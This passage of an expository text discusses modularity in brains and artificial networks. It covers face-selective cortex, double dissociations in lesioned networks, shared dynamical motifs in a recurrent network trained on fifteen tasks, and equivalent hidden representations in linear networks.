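| Only those that responded most to faces | 83% |

Even the small region that responded most strongly to faces distinguished every category except shoes at better than chance. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the brain represents faces and objects by wide, overlapping patterns in which weak responses matter as much as strong ones. They compared this to colour vision, where a strong "red" signal can belong to a more orange or a more violet hue, depending on weaker signals in other cells.

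This finding is compatible with the existence of a face-selective region. Suppose that a region has only two voxels, which respond as follows:

| | Faces | Shoes | Bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Voxel 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The average response is more than three times as strong for faces as for anything else, but it is the same for shoes and bottles, which the pattern separates perfectly. Kanwisher's comparison used something like the bottom row, and Haxby's used the two rows above it. Both can correctly describe the same neurons.

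Cowell and Cottrell (2013), in *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?*, used a working model to show the same compatibility. They trained 12 networks on 240 of the photographs from Haxby's study. Each network's units formed a square grid in which neighbouring units learned to respond to similar images, and no network had a special mechanism for faces. When Cowell and Cottrell analysed the units as if they were voxels, the networks reproduced Haxby's result. They also reproduced a later finding by Spiridon and Kanwisher that information in the face region was more exclusively useful for recognising its preferred category than information in other regions was. Spiridon and Kanwisher had taken that as evidence of specialised face processing. The model shows that this pattern of fMRI results can arise without such processing, though it does not show that brains lack it.

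The face region carries information about shoes and bottles, but the brain may not use it. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) tested this by electrically stimulating one patient's face region while he looked at various objects. He saw an illusory face on top of the object, but the object itself did not appear to change. This supports the view that the region has a special role in seeing faces. However, the study involved only one patient, and an electric current is a crude way to disturb a finely distributed pattern.

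### From double dissociation to modules

Long before brain imaging, neuropsychologists divided the mind by studying which abilities people lose after brain damage. Their most valued evidence was the double dissociation. Some people with prosopagnosia can recognise most objects, for example, while a few patients recognise faces well and objects badly. The inference from such cases to separate modules goes roughly as follows:

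1. One patient does much better on task 1 than on task 2, and another does much better on task 2 than on task 1.
2. If the two tasks depended on a single system, damage would always spoil the more demanding task first.
3. The tasks must therefore depend on different parts, and each patient has damage to a different one.
4. Each of these parts is a module for its own task.

A single patient who has lost one ability but kept another is not enough to show that the two depend on separate parts, because the lost ability may demand more of the same part. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee. A person may be able to walk but not run because running demands more of the joint, not because walking and running use separate knees. Nobody with a bad knee can run but not walk, so finding such a person would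 suggest that something else was involved.

However, step 2 assumes that the same task is always the more demanding one. Bullinaria explains how this assumption can fail. Suppose that mild damage to a single system leaves patient A with 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while severe damage leaves patient B with 20% on task 1 and 40% on task 2. The patients have opposite weaknesses, but only because performance on task 1 falls faster as damage increases.

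Comparing the patients on each task removes this problem. Suppose performance on both tasks depends only on how much of one system remains intact, and having more of it never makes either task harder. If A does better than B on task 1, A must have more of the system intact, so A cannot do worse than B on task 2. If A does better on one task and B on the other, the patients must therefore differ in more than how much of one system is left.

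Two patients with reading disorders meet this stricter test. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. By the standard inference, abstract and concrete words should have separate modules.

Plaut tested that conclusion in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) on an artificial network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read 40 words. The network converts spelling into meaning and then meaning into pronunciation, using the same units for every word. A layer of ten intermediate units connects the spelling units to the meaning units. Ten more "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units, pulling a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word.

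The network represents concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract words. "Rope" has a shape, a material and a use, while "hint" has few such properties. The richer patterns engage the clean-up units strongly, so concrete words can often recover from errors in the direct path from spelling to meaning. Abstract words get less help from clean-up and depend more on the direct path. Removing connections at different places therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of word. The results shown here are averages over fifty random lesions of each kind.

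| | Abstract words correct | Concrete words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient CAV | 55% | 36% |
| Network without 70% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units | 42.7% | 28.4% |
| Patient PW | 13% | 67% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from spelling to intermediate units | 25.4% | 52.7% |

The two lesions produce a double dissociation that also meets the stricter test. The inference to different parts in step 3 is sound here, since the direct path and the clean-up units contribute differently. But step 4 fails, because the network has no part for abstract words and none for concrete words. Naming the direct path and the clean-up units after the words that each lesion harmed most would repeat the mistake made with the chip's Donkey Kong transistors.

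Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", because the two lesion sites do serve different functions. He also warns that small networks can produce double dissociations by accident. If a few units strongly affect a few items, they act as tiny modules, and removing one may impair performance on any kind of item. He and Nick Chater found that such effects disappeared in larger networks. This objection applies less to averages over fifty lesions than to single cases, though ten intermediate units is few by Bullinaria's standard.

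Malharin and colleagues note that individual random lesions at either of Plaut's two sites sometimes produced the opposite of the usual deficit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no intermediate or clean-up units, only connections from spelling to meaning and among the meaning units. They made 100 damaged copies to serve as simulated patients. Damage to the connections from spelling usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such cases as the tails of a bell curve, so a neuropsychologist who published only the two most striking patients would be reporting those tails.

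Removing connections among the units for meaning produced a more consistent result, a greater loss of concrete words. So even this very simple network had developed some division of labour that nobody had built into it.

### Specialisation that training produces

Researchers can use networks that learn to recognise pictures to study why a face region should exist at all. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture to either recognise faces or categorise objects. *A tale of two lexica* reports that each network was worse than the other at the task it had not been trained on, so features that suit one task evidently suit the other less well. Dobs and colleagues also trained networks on both tasks together, and these developed largely separate systems for faces and objects, although the division had not been built in. The researchers argue that this happened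 because separate systems are a good way to perform both tasks.

That network was still trained to identify faces. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a network on 1.2 million varied photographs without any labels. They used contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered versions of the same photograph similar vectors while keeping different photographs distinguishable. They then applied the same kind of localizer used in brain imaging and found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words.

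*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* had suggested that some face selectivity can appear without training. Prince and colleagues also tested this, and found that 35.7% of units in one late layer were selective for one of the four categories after training, compared with 14.6% before it. But the untrained units lost their preferences when tested on a second set of pictures, so learning seems necessary for reliable selectivity.

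Next they silenced each group of units and measured how well a simple classifier could still recognise 1,000 categories from the network's output. Silencing the face units cut accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points for the ten categories where it fell most. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. Silencing random groups of the same size caused no such selective losses. Silencing a group tended to reduce accuracy more for categories that normally activated it more strongly (average correlation −0.57).

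Prince and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile the modular and distributed views. The selective units develop together as parts of one code for telling all the images apart, but different kinds of image take partly separate routes through the network. Like Dobs and colleagues, they explain the specialization without built-in modules, but they attribute it to the variety of the images rather than the demands of two separate tasks.

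To compare the network with brains, the researchers used its face units to predict how eight people's face areas responded to 515 varied natural photographs. The predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.58, against 0.32 for a network trained only to identify faces. This is evidence that the face area's responses reflect experience with more than faces. It is weaker evidence against a specialised face system, because a network trained only on faces was poorly prepared for such varied photographs.

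The match between types of unit and brain regions also depended on how Prince and colleagues compared them. They allowed only positive weights and favoured solutions with few units. With ordinary linear regression, scene units could predict face areas reasonably well, because the regression could combine and reverse their responses. The restrictions are defensible because they keep the original units recognisable, but using them assumes that individual units are meaningful parts.

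Newer work supports the view that general visual learning can explain much of the brain's selectivity for categories such as faces. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested whether networks trained without labels share the finer preferences of human face and place areas, such as those for curved shapes, animate things or objects of a certain real-world size. The networks' selective units reproduced most of these effects. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied the tendency to see faces in things like electrical sockets. Networks represented such images more like human brains do when their training included categorising objects. Learning about objects thus seems to affect what counts as a face, which is hard to reconcile with the view that face and object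 recognition are independent.

Other evidence points to specialised function. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes networks fitted only to recordings from particular brain areas. The network fitted to the fusiform face area identified faces better than those fitted to other areas, and better than a network trained on a visual task. A region can apparently be useful mainly for faces even if it acquired that role through general learning.

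### Whether "face" is the right label

All these experiments took the category "face" from psychology and everyday life, but the region might perform an operation that faces need more than most objects do. The best-known alternative label is expertise. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* explains that some researchers think the region distinguishes individual members of any category a person knows well. They have reported stronger responses in people with expertise in cars, birds or chess, and in people trained to recognise invented objects called Greebles.

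Greebles were meant to separate the effects of expertise from the effects of faces, but they may look too much like faces to do so. The title *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result of appropriate expertise training or caused by Greebles' face likeness?* shows that the issue was still open in 2023.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has raised the problem for brain imaging in general. A cognitive ontology is a list of the mental processes a science recognises and how they are related. Researchers usually take theirs from psychology and look for a brain region to match each process. But psychologists developed categories such as attention and working memory largely to explain behaviour, and brains may be organised differently.

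Poldrack has also criticised "reverse inference", in which a researcher sees activity in a region and concludes that a particular process was going on. If F is face processing and A is activity in the region, Bayes' theorem gives

P(F | A) = P(A | F)P(F) / [P(A | F)P(F) + P(A | not F)P(not F)].

Suppose that half of all tasks involve faces and that the region is active in 90% of those face tasks. If it is also active in 30% of the other tasks, there is a 75% chance that a task that activates it involves faces. If it is active in 60% of the other tasks, that chance falls to 60%. The calculation also assumes that "face processing" is a sensible category for sorting tasks, and data sorted this way cannot test that assumption.

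One reply is that researchers can treat the labels as guesses and revise them as evidence comes in. They can merge two labels if the supposedly different processes always produce indistinguishable activity, and split a label if it covers tasks that the brain processes differently. The lesions in Prince's network are a good test case. Silencing the "face" units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of categories whose photographs often include people, such as seat belts and cradles. Silencing the "word" units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. The effect on insects may arise only because the training photographs contained little text, but Prince and colleagues also suggest that early experience with thin-lined objects could prepare the visual system for letters.

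A label such as "thin lines" would improve on "words" only if it predicted more, for instance which unfamiliar objects would become hard to recognise after damage. Researchers can test such predictions in a network with thousands of pictures. Prince and colleagues leave open whether damage to the corresponding human regions would produce the same graded losses or affect only a few special categories.

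## A recurrent network trained on fifteen tasks

The face studies looked for parts with a physical or network location, such as voxels, regions or groups of units. A part can also be a pattern of change in activity over time. Recurrent networks are well suited to studying such patterns because their units feed activations back to one another, so activity keeps changing during a task. Researchers who trained a recurrent network on fifteen short tasks found the same patterns of change in several of the tasks.

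### Fixed points and attractors

An ordinary image-recognition network passes its input through its layers once. A recurrent network updates the same units at every time step, using both the current input and the units' own previous activations. If h is the vector of activations (the network's state) and u is the input, the update is

h(t+1) = (1 − γ)h(t) + γσ(Rh(t) + Vu(t) + b).

The matrix R holds the weights between units, V holds the weights from the inputs, and b is a constant for each unit. The function σ acts on each unit separately. With γ = 0.2, each new activation is 80% of the old one plus 20% of a newly computed value, so the state changes gradually. A third set of weights maps the state to the output.

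When the input stays constant, the update may leave some states unchanged. These are called fixed points. To see what happens near one, we can move the state slightly away from it and follow the gap. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the gap by a constant λ, which may differ from one direction to another. A gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.11 after ten steps if λ = 0.8, stays at 1 if λ = 1, and grows to about 6.2 if λ = 1.2.

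A fixed point is an attractor if gaps shrink in every direction, because nearby states then settle there. If gaps shrink in some directions and grow in others, the point is a saddle. Saddles are useful for decisions because states on either side of one move away in opposite directions. Directions in which λ is close to 1 are useful for memory because gaps along them stay nearly the same size.

A ring attractor is a closed loop of fixed points. If the network's activity is pushed off the loop, it returns, but if it is moved along the loop, it stays at the new position. The network can therefore store any angle as a position on the ring, whereas two separate attractors can store only a choice between two options.

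### From clusters to dynamics

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. They measured how much each unit's activation varied between stimuli in each task. Units with similar profiles across tasks formed clusters, and silencing a cluster impaired a set of related tasks. One cluster, for instance, specialised in tasks that require responding in the direction opposite the stimulus.

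The clusters showed which units worked on related tasks but not how the units performed them. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) tried to explain this by treating patterns of dynamics as the network's parts. They simplified the stimuli to make the network easier to analyse, which meant dropping five of the tasks.

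| Family | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | 2 | Wait for a signal, then respond towards a visible stimulus (Pro) or away from it (Anti) |
| Memory response | 2 | The same, but the stimulus disappears before the response |
| Reaction | 2 | Respond towards or away from the stimulus at once |
| Decision-making | 5 | Respond towards the stronger of two successive stimuli |
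| Matching | 4 | Respond if two successive stimuli match by angle or by category |

The network receives 20 numbers. One is a fixation signal, and the network should normally withhold its response until this drops to zero. Four describe the stimuli, with two numbers for each of two "modalities", which are the sine and cosine of the stimulus's angle multiplied by its strength. The other 15 indicate the task, with a 1 for the current task and a 0 for the rest, so they contain no information about which tasks are alike. Three outputs indicate whether the network is responding and in which direction. A response counts as correct if it is within 18° of the target.

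Driscoll and colleagues use "dynamical motif" for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out a computation under a particular input. A dynamical motif is therefore a kind of computational motif. The concept also fits the Hopfieldian view, in which computation is movement through a space of states.

### Storing an angle and then using it

The simplest example is a network trained only on MemoryPro, the task of remembering a stimulus's angle and later responding in that direction. Each trial has four periods:

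1. **Context.** The network receives the task and fixation signals. Its state settles at a fixed point in the middle of a ring of other fixed points.
2. **Stimulus.** An angle appears. The new input changes the fixed points, and the state moves out from the centre towards one whose position depends on the angle.
3. **Memory.** The stimulus disappears. The input is now the same as in the context period, so the fixed points are the same too. But the state starts away from the centre, and it settles on the ring.
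4. **Response.** The fixation signal drops to zero. The ring takes up a new orientation in which it affects the output, and the network responds at the stored angle.

The last step depends on which directions the output weights read. Suppose that a state consists of four numbers, that the output reads only the last two, and that a ring tilted by β stores the angle θ as

(cos β cos θ, cos β sin θ, sin β cos θ, sin β sin θ).

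The output is (0, 0) for every θ when β = 0, and (cos θ, sin θ), the correct response, when β = 90°. The state contains the angle in both periods, so a probe could recover it in either, but the angle affects behaviour only once the ring has turned.

The ring is a representational motif because position on it stands for an angle, but its dynamics also store that angle. Someone looking only at activations could miss the storage, because the states for different angles also spread out in an orderly way during the stimulus period, when the stimulus holds them in place. During the memory period, the network's own dynamics have to hold them there.

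### When two tasks share a motif

The rings in the memory and response periods might be two separate structures. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues gave the network mixtures of the two inputs,

(1 − α)u(memory) + αu(response),

and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step, they searched for fixed points. They found an approximate ring at every intermediate value, moving smoothly from one orientation to the other, and concluded that both periods used the same ring.

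The same test works between tasks. A network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti receives identical stimuli in the two tasks but must respond in opposite directions. For each mixture of the two task signals, the researchers found two stable fixed points during the stimulus period, with an unstable one between them. The unstable point moves as the mixture changes, and the network's state ends up at a different stable point in each task. From then on, both tasks store the response direction on the same ring, so in MemoryAnti the network reverses the stimulus direction before storing it.

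In a network trained on all 15 tasks, two category-matching tasks share a different memory. Both require the network to remember only whether the first angle was above or below 180°, which it stores with two point attractors. During the stimulus in both tasks, an unstable fixed point also pushes the state away from the boundary between the categories. By contrast, the fixed points for DelayAnti and ReactPro are not continuously connected. As the researchers mixed these two task signals, the relevant fixed point changed stability and jumped to a different location, a qualitative change in the dynamics called a bifurcation.

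The test is better at showing that tasks share a motif than that they don't. A smooth path between two inputs is evidence of sharing, but when the straight path contains a bifurcation, another path might still be smooth. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge this and say that checking every path would be impractical. They also found that pairs of tasks lay along a continuum of similarity instead of falling into two groups. Tasks without common fixed points may still have similar dynamics, so whether two tasks use the same motif can be a matter of degree. The researchers also used "fixed point" loosely, to include states that move very slowly.

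*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) reports a later analysis of a network trained on 15 tasks from the same family. In MemoryPro, the network had a family of nearly neutral fixed points when the fixation signal was close to 1. When the signal was 0, it had a single stable fixed point, which cannot keep an angle indefinitely once the stimulus has gone. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, since Driscoll and colleagues found their continuous ring in a network trained on one task, but it suggests that the way a network turns a memory into a response may vary with its training.

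Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether networks share motifs only because they have too few units to do otherwise. They trained networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise in their inputs or units. To their surprise, these networks still shared motifs, although the arrangement of the fixed points differed between networks.

### Motifs and units

To see which units contribute to which motifs, Driscoll and colleagues refined the earlier measure by calculating how much each unit's activation varied across stimuli in each period of each task, rather than over the whole task. When they sorted the results, they found blocks in which a group of units varied strongly during a group of periods with similar demands. For example, one cluster of units was active when the network responded to a remembered stimulus, and another when it reacted immediately to a new one.

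The researchers repeated this analysis on three networks at each of 48 settings, which differed in features such as architecture and activation function. Trained networks grouped the task periods more like one another than like untrained networks, so the grouping came mostly from training.

Whether a motif had its own units depended on the activation function. Two of the functions tested, softplus (ln(1 + eˣ)) and tanh with its negative values replaced by zero, never give negative activations. In networks with these functions, most units varied strongly in only some of the task periods. Networks with ordinary tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, had no such clear division of units. But the relationships between their task periods were similar to those in the other networks, so the clusters were still present along directions that combined multiple units.

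The explanation starts from interference. Two motifs interfere least if they use perpendicular directions in activation space, which means that the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. With negative values this is easy even if both use every unit:

(1, 1) · (1, −1) = 1 − 1 = 0.

If no entry is negative, none of the products can cancel. Their sum is zero only if every product is zero, as in

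(1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0 + 0 = 0,

and then the two patterns have no active units in common. Positive activations are not quite enough by themselves, because units could still vary up and down around a high average. But the training also penalised high activity, which makes a high average costly. Together, the two conditions favour separate units for separate motifs.

Yang and colleagues had also found that the activation function mattered more than anything else they varied, but in their networks the main difference was between functions that saturate and functions that don't. More than 80% of their networks with softplus or another non-saturating function formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with ordinary or non-negative tanh formed only two, the minimum that the method allowed. The studies measured different things and used different penalties on activity, which may explain the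 disagreement. Non-negative tanh would distinguish the effect of sign from the effect of saturation, since it is positive like softplus but levels off like ordinary tanh.

The tanh networks show that a computational part need not be localised. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, a researcher could correctly decompose such a network into motifs and still fail to assign each motif to a set of units. Someone who searched only for clusters of units would wrongly conclude that the tanh networks had no modular organisation, although they handle the tasks with similar shared operations.

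### Silencing clusters

Where motifs correspond to units, researchers can test what the units contribute by lesioning them. Driscoll and colleagues silenced clusters of units in a 128-unit softplus network throughout each trial. They then measured the damaged network's performance and searched for its fixed points.

| Operation of the silenced cluster | Dynamics it disrupted | Dynamics it left largely intact |
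|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | Response periods of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti | Stimulus periods of the same tasks |
| Reversing the stimulus | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Processing modality 1 | Decisions about modality 1 | Decisions about modality 2 |
| Processing modality 2 | Decisions about modality 2 | Decisions about modality 1 |
| Remembering a category | Category matching | Memory in decisions about modality 1 |
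| Remembering an angle | Memory in decisions about modality 1 | Category matching |

The delayed-response lesion is the most informative. The network's state still moved to about the right place during the stimulus, but the ring of fixed points barely rotated towards the output after the fixation signal dropped. Because the lesion impaired memory tasks, someone who looked only at which tasks failed could have labelled the lesioned units a "memory cluster". The fixed points show that the network failed to turn a stored angle into a response.

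This improves on the microprocessor lesions, where failure in one game wrongly suggested that a transistor was specialised for that game. Driscoll and colleagues could check which operation the damage disrupted and whether other tasks used it. The link between clusters and motifs is still imprecise, because the number of clusters depends on a threshold they call arbitrary, and for both kinds of memory they silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

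### Learning a task with 256 numbers

If motifs are reusable parts, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on various sets of tasks, then froze every weight except those from the new task's signal. In a network of 256 units, this leaves 256 of about 71,700 parameters adjustable, less than 0.4%. The network must perform the new task using the existing interactions between its units.

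The new task was MemoryAnti, which requires the network to reverse an angle and store it. The researchers trained five networks in each condition.

| Earlier training | Relevant motifs available | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Reversal and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Reversal and memory | About as fast and as accurate |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
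| None | Neither | Slow or unsuccessful |

Training on two tasks was about as useful as training on 14, provided that the two supplied both motifs. When networks that lacked the reversal motif eventually learned the task, they developed new dynamics for the stimulus period but still used the old memory ring. This is good evidence that the two motifs are separable.

The method worked less well for tasks with unusual dynamics. When the researchers held out each task in turn, networks ended up performing worse on the two tasks that require matching stimuli by angle than they did with full training. ReactAnti also had dynamics of its own, but networks learned it easily with either method, so tasks with a unique motif are not always harder to learn.

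Yang and colleagues had earlier found that some new tasks need no training at all. Their network could perform a delayed version of the Anti task if they combined the signals for three other tasks:

Anti + (Delayed Go − Go).

The difference in brackets seems to supply the memory component. The same arithmetic failed for a matching task. Driscoll and colleagues say nobody has yet explained why adding inputs combines motifs when it works.

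Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, tried a different kind of reuse. They built a main network whose recurrent weight matrix was a sum of rank-one pieces, and added a smaller network that could strengthen or weaken each piece during a task. After training both on three tasks, they froze the main network and retrained the smaller one on MemoryAnti. The combined network reached high accuracy more consistently than a comparison network whose input weights they retrained, even though the comparison had more adjustable parameters.

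In one of these networks, the state drifted off the ring and back towards the centre during the memory period, but its direction from the centre still indicated the angle. "Remember an angle" can therefore correctly describe the function of several networks even if only some of them use a ring attractor.

### How far the tasks determine the parts

The 15 tasks appear to be built from a few shared operations, such as remembering, reversing and categorising, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a network trained on them develops similar operations. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the motifs are modular because the tasks are, though they add that the learning process could also play a role.

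The design of the tasks did not fully determine the outcome. The network received no information about which tasks were related, and the large networks had enough units to solve them separately. The network also developed distinctive dynamics for ReactAnti, although the task's name suggests that it would reuse the reversal operation from the other Anti tasks. The researchers' labels were a good but imperfect guide to the network's parts. The experiment provides much less evidence about what parts would develop in a network whose tasks had no obvious common components.

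Evidence from other tasks is limited but encouraging. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five tasks involving choices between options. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions in activation space. The fifth, which required memory because it presented its options in sequence, used a nearly perpendicular set. But these tasks also have common elements, so they do not remove the objection. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) instead builds separate modules into the network from the start. Such a network can solve new tasks by working out which modules to combine, but it provides no evidence that ordinary training produces modules.

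The choice to divide tasks into periods also affects the results. Driscoll and colleagues defend it on the grounds that every change of input changes the network's dynamics, so each period has its own fixed points. This is a principled reason when inputs change abruptly and then stay constant, but they warn that their method may work poorly when inputs change continuously, as in tracking a moving object. They also varied the length of the periods widely so that the network could not predict when the next one would begin, and found that this simplified the fixed points. None of the tasks required precisely timed rhythms, which other networks produce with repeating cycles.

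*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) offers a check that does not depend on finding fixed points, comparing tasks by how small disturbances spread through a 256-unit network trained on the same 15 tasks. Their effects stayed comparatively local in tasks that require an immediate reaction, while in memory tasks the network developed pathways that carried them across the delay. This supports the distinction between reaction and memory, but it does not show that each motif is a separate part.

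It is an open question whether animals use similar motifs. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan points out that it is unclear what role motifs would play when a mouse is just moving around its cage. She also notes that these networks have no bodies. Mac Shine, who studies neural systems, expects a mouse's solution to be far more complicated than the network's, but thinks the motifs give researchers a first idea of what to look for.

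Yang and colleagues also found that units were less specialised in networks trained on tasks one after another, with a method that protected earlier learning, than in networks trained on all the tasks at once. Recordings from monkeys performing two similar decision tasks looked more like the sequentially trained networks. The absence of clear clusters in an animal's brain would therefore be weak evidence against shared motifs, especially since the tanh networks have motifs without clusters of units.

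### Recovering dynamics from recordings

The interpolation test requires the network's update equation and full control over its inputs. Neuroscientists have neither for a brain. They can instead fit a model to recorded activity and study the model's dynamics, but they need to know whether its fixed points resemble the brain's.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test such models on artificial data. The researchers train a network on a task and use its activity to simulate the irregular firing of neurons. They then use other models to reconstruct the activity from the simulated recordings, and compare the results with the original network. The ground truth consists of the network's activity, inputs and dynamics, and doesn't include an agreed list of parts.

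The 15 tasks are one of the benchmark's three datasets. Versteeg and colleagues, who include Driscoll and Sussillo, trained a network with a different architecture on these tasks and again found a ring that turned towards the output in MemoryPro. Two non-linear models reproduced the general shape of the activity in this task. During the memory period, a linear model made large errors that would have caused a premature response.

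Reproducing activity is only a first step. In the benchmark's simplest task, a network has to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. Versteeg and colleagues fitted 30 models of different sizes to the simulated recordings. The smallest did not capture the activity well, while larger ones increasingly had patterns that the original network did not. Earlier research had found that models with such extra patterns can even predict new recordings better, so prediction alone is an unreliable way to choose between models.

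The hardest problem arises when a model has to infer the inputs as well. Consider two rules for a single number x:

x(t+1) = x(t)

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5

If x starts at 1, both rules keep it there. Under the first rule, x keeps its value without any input. Under the second, x stays at 1 only because of a constant input of 0.5, and would otherwise decay to zero. Recordings of x would be identical in the two cases, although only the first system has a memory.

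Versteeg and colleagues found the same confusion in models of the three-channel task. Some models reproduced the network's activity almost perfectly but inferred the wrong inputs. Those models lacked the right fixed points, while the models that inferred the inputs accurately had them. The benchmark study did not run this test on the 15-task network, but a similar mistake there could make a ring held in place by an outside signal look like a memory, or the reverse.

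Knowing the inputs is still not always enough. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* constructs two simple networks with identical activity and the same values of λ but different connections. A pair of this kind is easy to write down:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + cy(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t)

If x starts at 1 and y at 0, y stays at zero, so the activity is the same for every c. The values of λ are also 0.9 and 0.5 for every c. But a disturbance to y spreads to x unless c = 0.

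Disturbing the system would reveal the difference in both examples. A push from 1 to 1.2 would last under the first memory rule and fade under the second. Versteeg and colleagues suggest simulated disturbances as one way to judge inferred inputs. Their benchmark includes measures of reconstruction and simplicity that work on real recordings, but its measure of input accuracy requires the true inputs, which experimenters usually cannot observe in a brain.

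## Networks that compute the same function with different representations

Two systems can have identical activity but different mechanisms, as in the example of the two rules for holding a number at 1. Two networks can also give the same output for every input while their hidden units (those between input and output) have quite different activations. A researcher who divides networks by their activations may then find different parts in two networks that compute the same function.

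### Rescaling a hidden layer

The simplest case is a linear network with two layers of weights. The first matrix, W₁, turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns these into the output:

y = W₂W₁x

Now take any invertible matrix G, which means that another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹. The new output is

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁x = W₂W₁x.

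The output is the same as before for every x, but the hidden activations have changed from h to Gh.

Suppose the network has two inputs with equal variance v and both weight matrices are the identity, so it copies its inputs. Let G = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first hidden activation by 10 and the second by 0.1.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | (x₁, x₂) | (10x₁, 0.1x₂) |
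| Their variances | v and v | 100v and 0.01v |
| First unit's share of the variance | 50% | 99.99% |
| Output | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, x₂) |

Each rescaled unit still determines one of the two outputs, because the outgoing weights are now 0.1 and 10. Silencing either unit would do equal damage, although someone who judged the units by their variance would dismiss the second as noise.

The same rescaling works with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, because multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. In a linear network, G can also mix the units. If its rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden activations become x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, as in the earlier example of two quantities encoded in two units. So a network with one quantity per unit can compute the same function as one in which every unit mixes both.

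### Constraints that tie representation to function

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives every pair of weight matrices that minimizes a two-layer linear network's training error. These networks can vary in more ways than G provides, because the first layer can pass on information irrelevant to the task as long as the second layer discards it or cancels it out. In one example, the network had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

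To compare solutions, they used a table of similarities between inputs. Each entry multiplies the corresponding activations for two inputs and adds up the products. If the columns of H are the hidden activations for each input, the table is HᵀH, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Replacing H by GH gives

HᵀGᵀGH.

Rotations and reflections leave the table unchanged because GᵀG is the identity for them, but rescaling by diag(10, 0.1) changes it. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine this table, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on which solution the network uses. They then asked which further requirements make representations task-specific. Here "smallest" means having the smallest sum of squared entries.

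| Requirement besides the lowest training error | Representation |
|---|---|
| None | Task-agnostic |
| Smallest overall matrix W₂W₁ | Task-agnostic |
| Smallest hidden activations and second-layer weights | Task-specific |
| Smallest weights in both layers | Task-specific |

Requiring robustness to noisy inputs narrows the solutions no further than the second row, because the noise passes through the whole product W₂W₁, which G does not change. Requiring good performance on new data does not narrow them further either, because that performance also depends only on the overall mapping.

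Noise in the weights has a different effect because it disturbs each layer separately. In the two-unit example, suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, and that each of the eight weights receives independent noise of small variance s². With G = diag(g₁, g₂), the expected squared error is approximately

2s²(g₁² + 1/g₁² + g₂² + 1/g₂²).

The bracket equals 4 for the original network and 200.02 for the rescaled one, so the rescaled network is about 50 times as sensitive. The bracket is also the sum of the squared weights, so in this example the networks with the smallest weights are also the most robust to weight noise. Braun and colleagues show that, in general, robustness to weight noise selects the third row of the table.

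Even these requirements allow rotations of the hidden activations. They fix how similar the network's overall representations of any two inputs are, but not what each unit responds to, which matters for whether a network has one correct decomposition.

Researchers often compare two systems by measuring how well one's activations predict the other's by linear regression. Prince and colleagues used a restricted version of this method to compare their network with human face areas. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the linear regression score depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Neuroscientists have also found that the brain activity behind a stable behaviour can drift over time. In the simulations, a decoder trained on the initial hidden activations soon failed as the network moved between equivalent solutions, although the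 network's outputs never changed. Drift alone therefore does not show that a brain area has changed its function.

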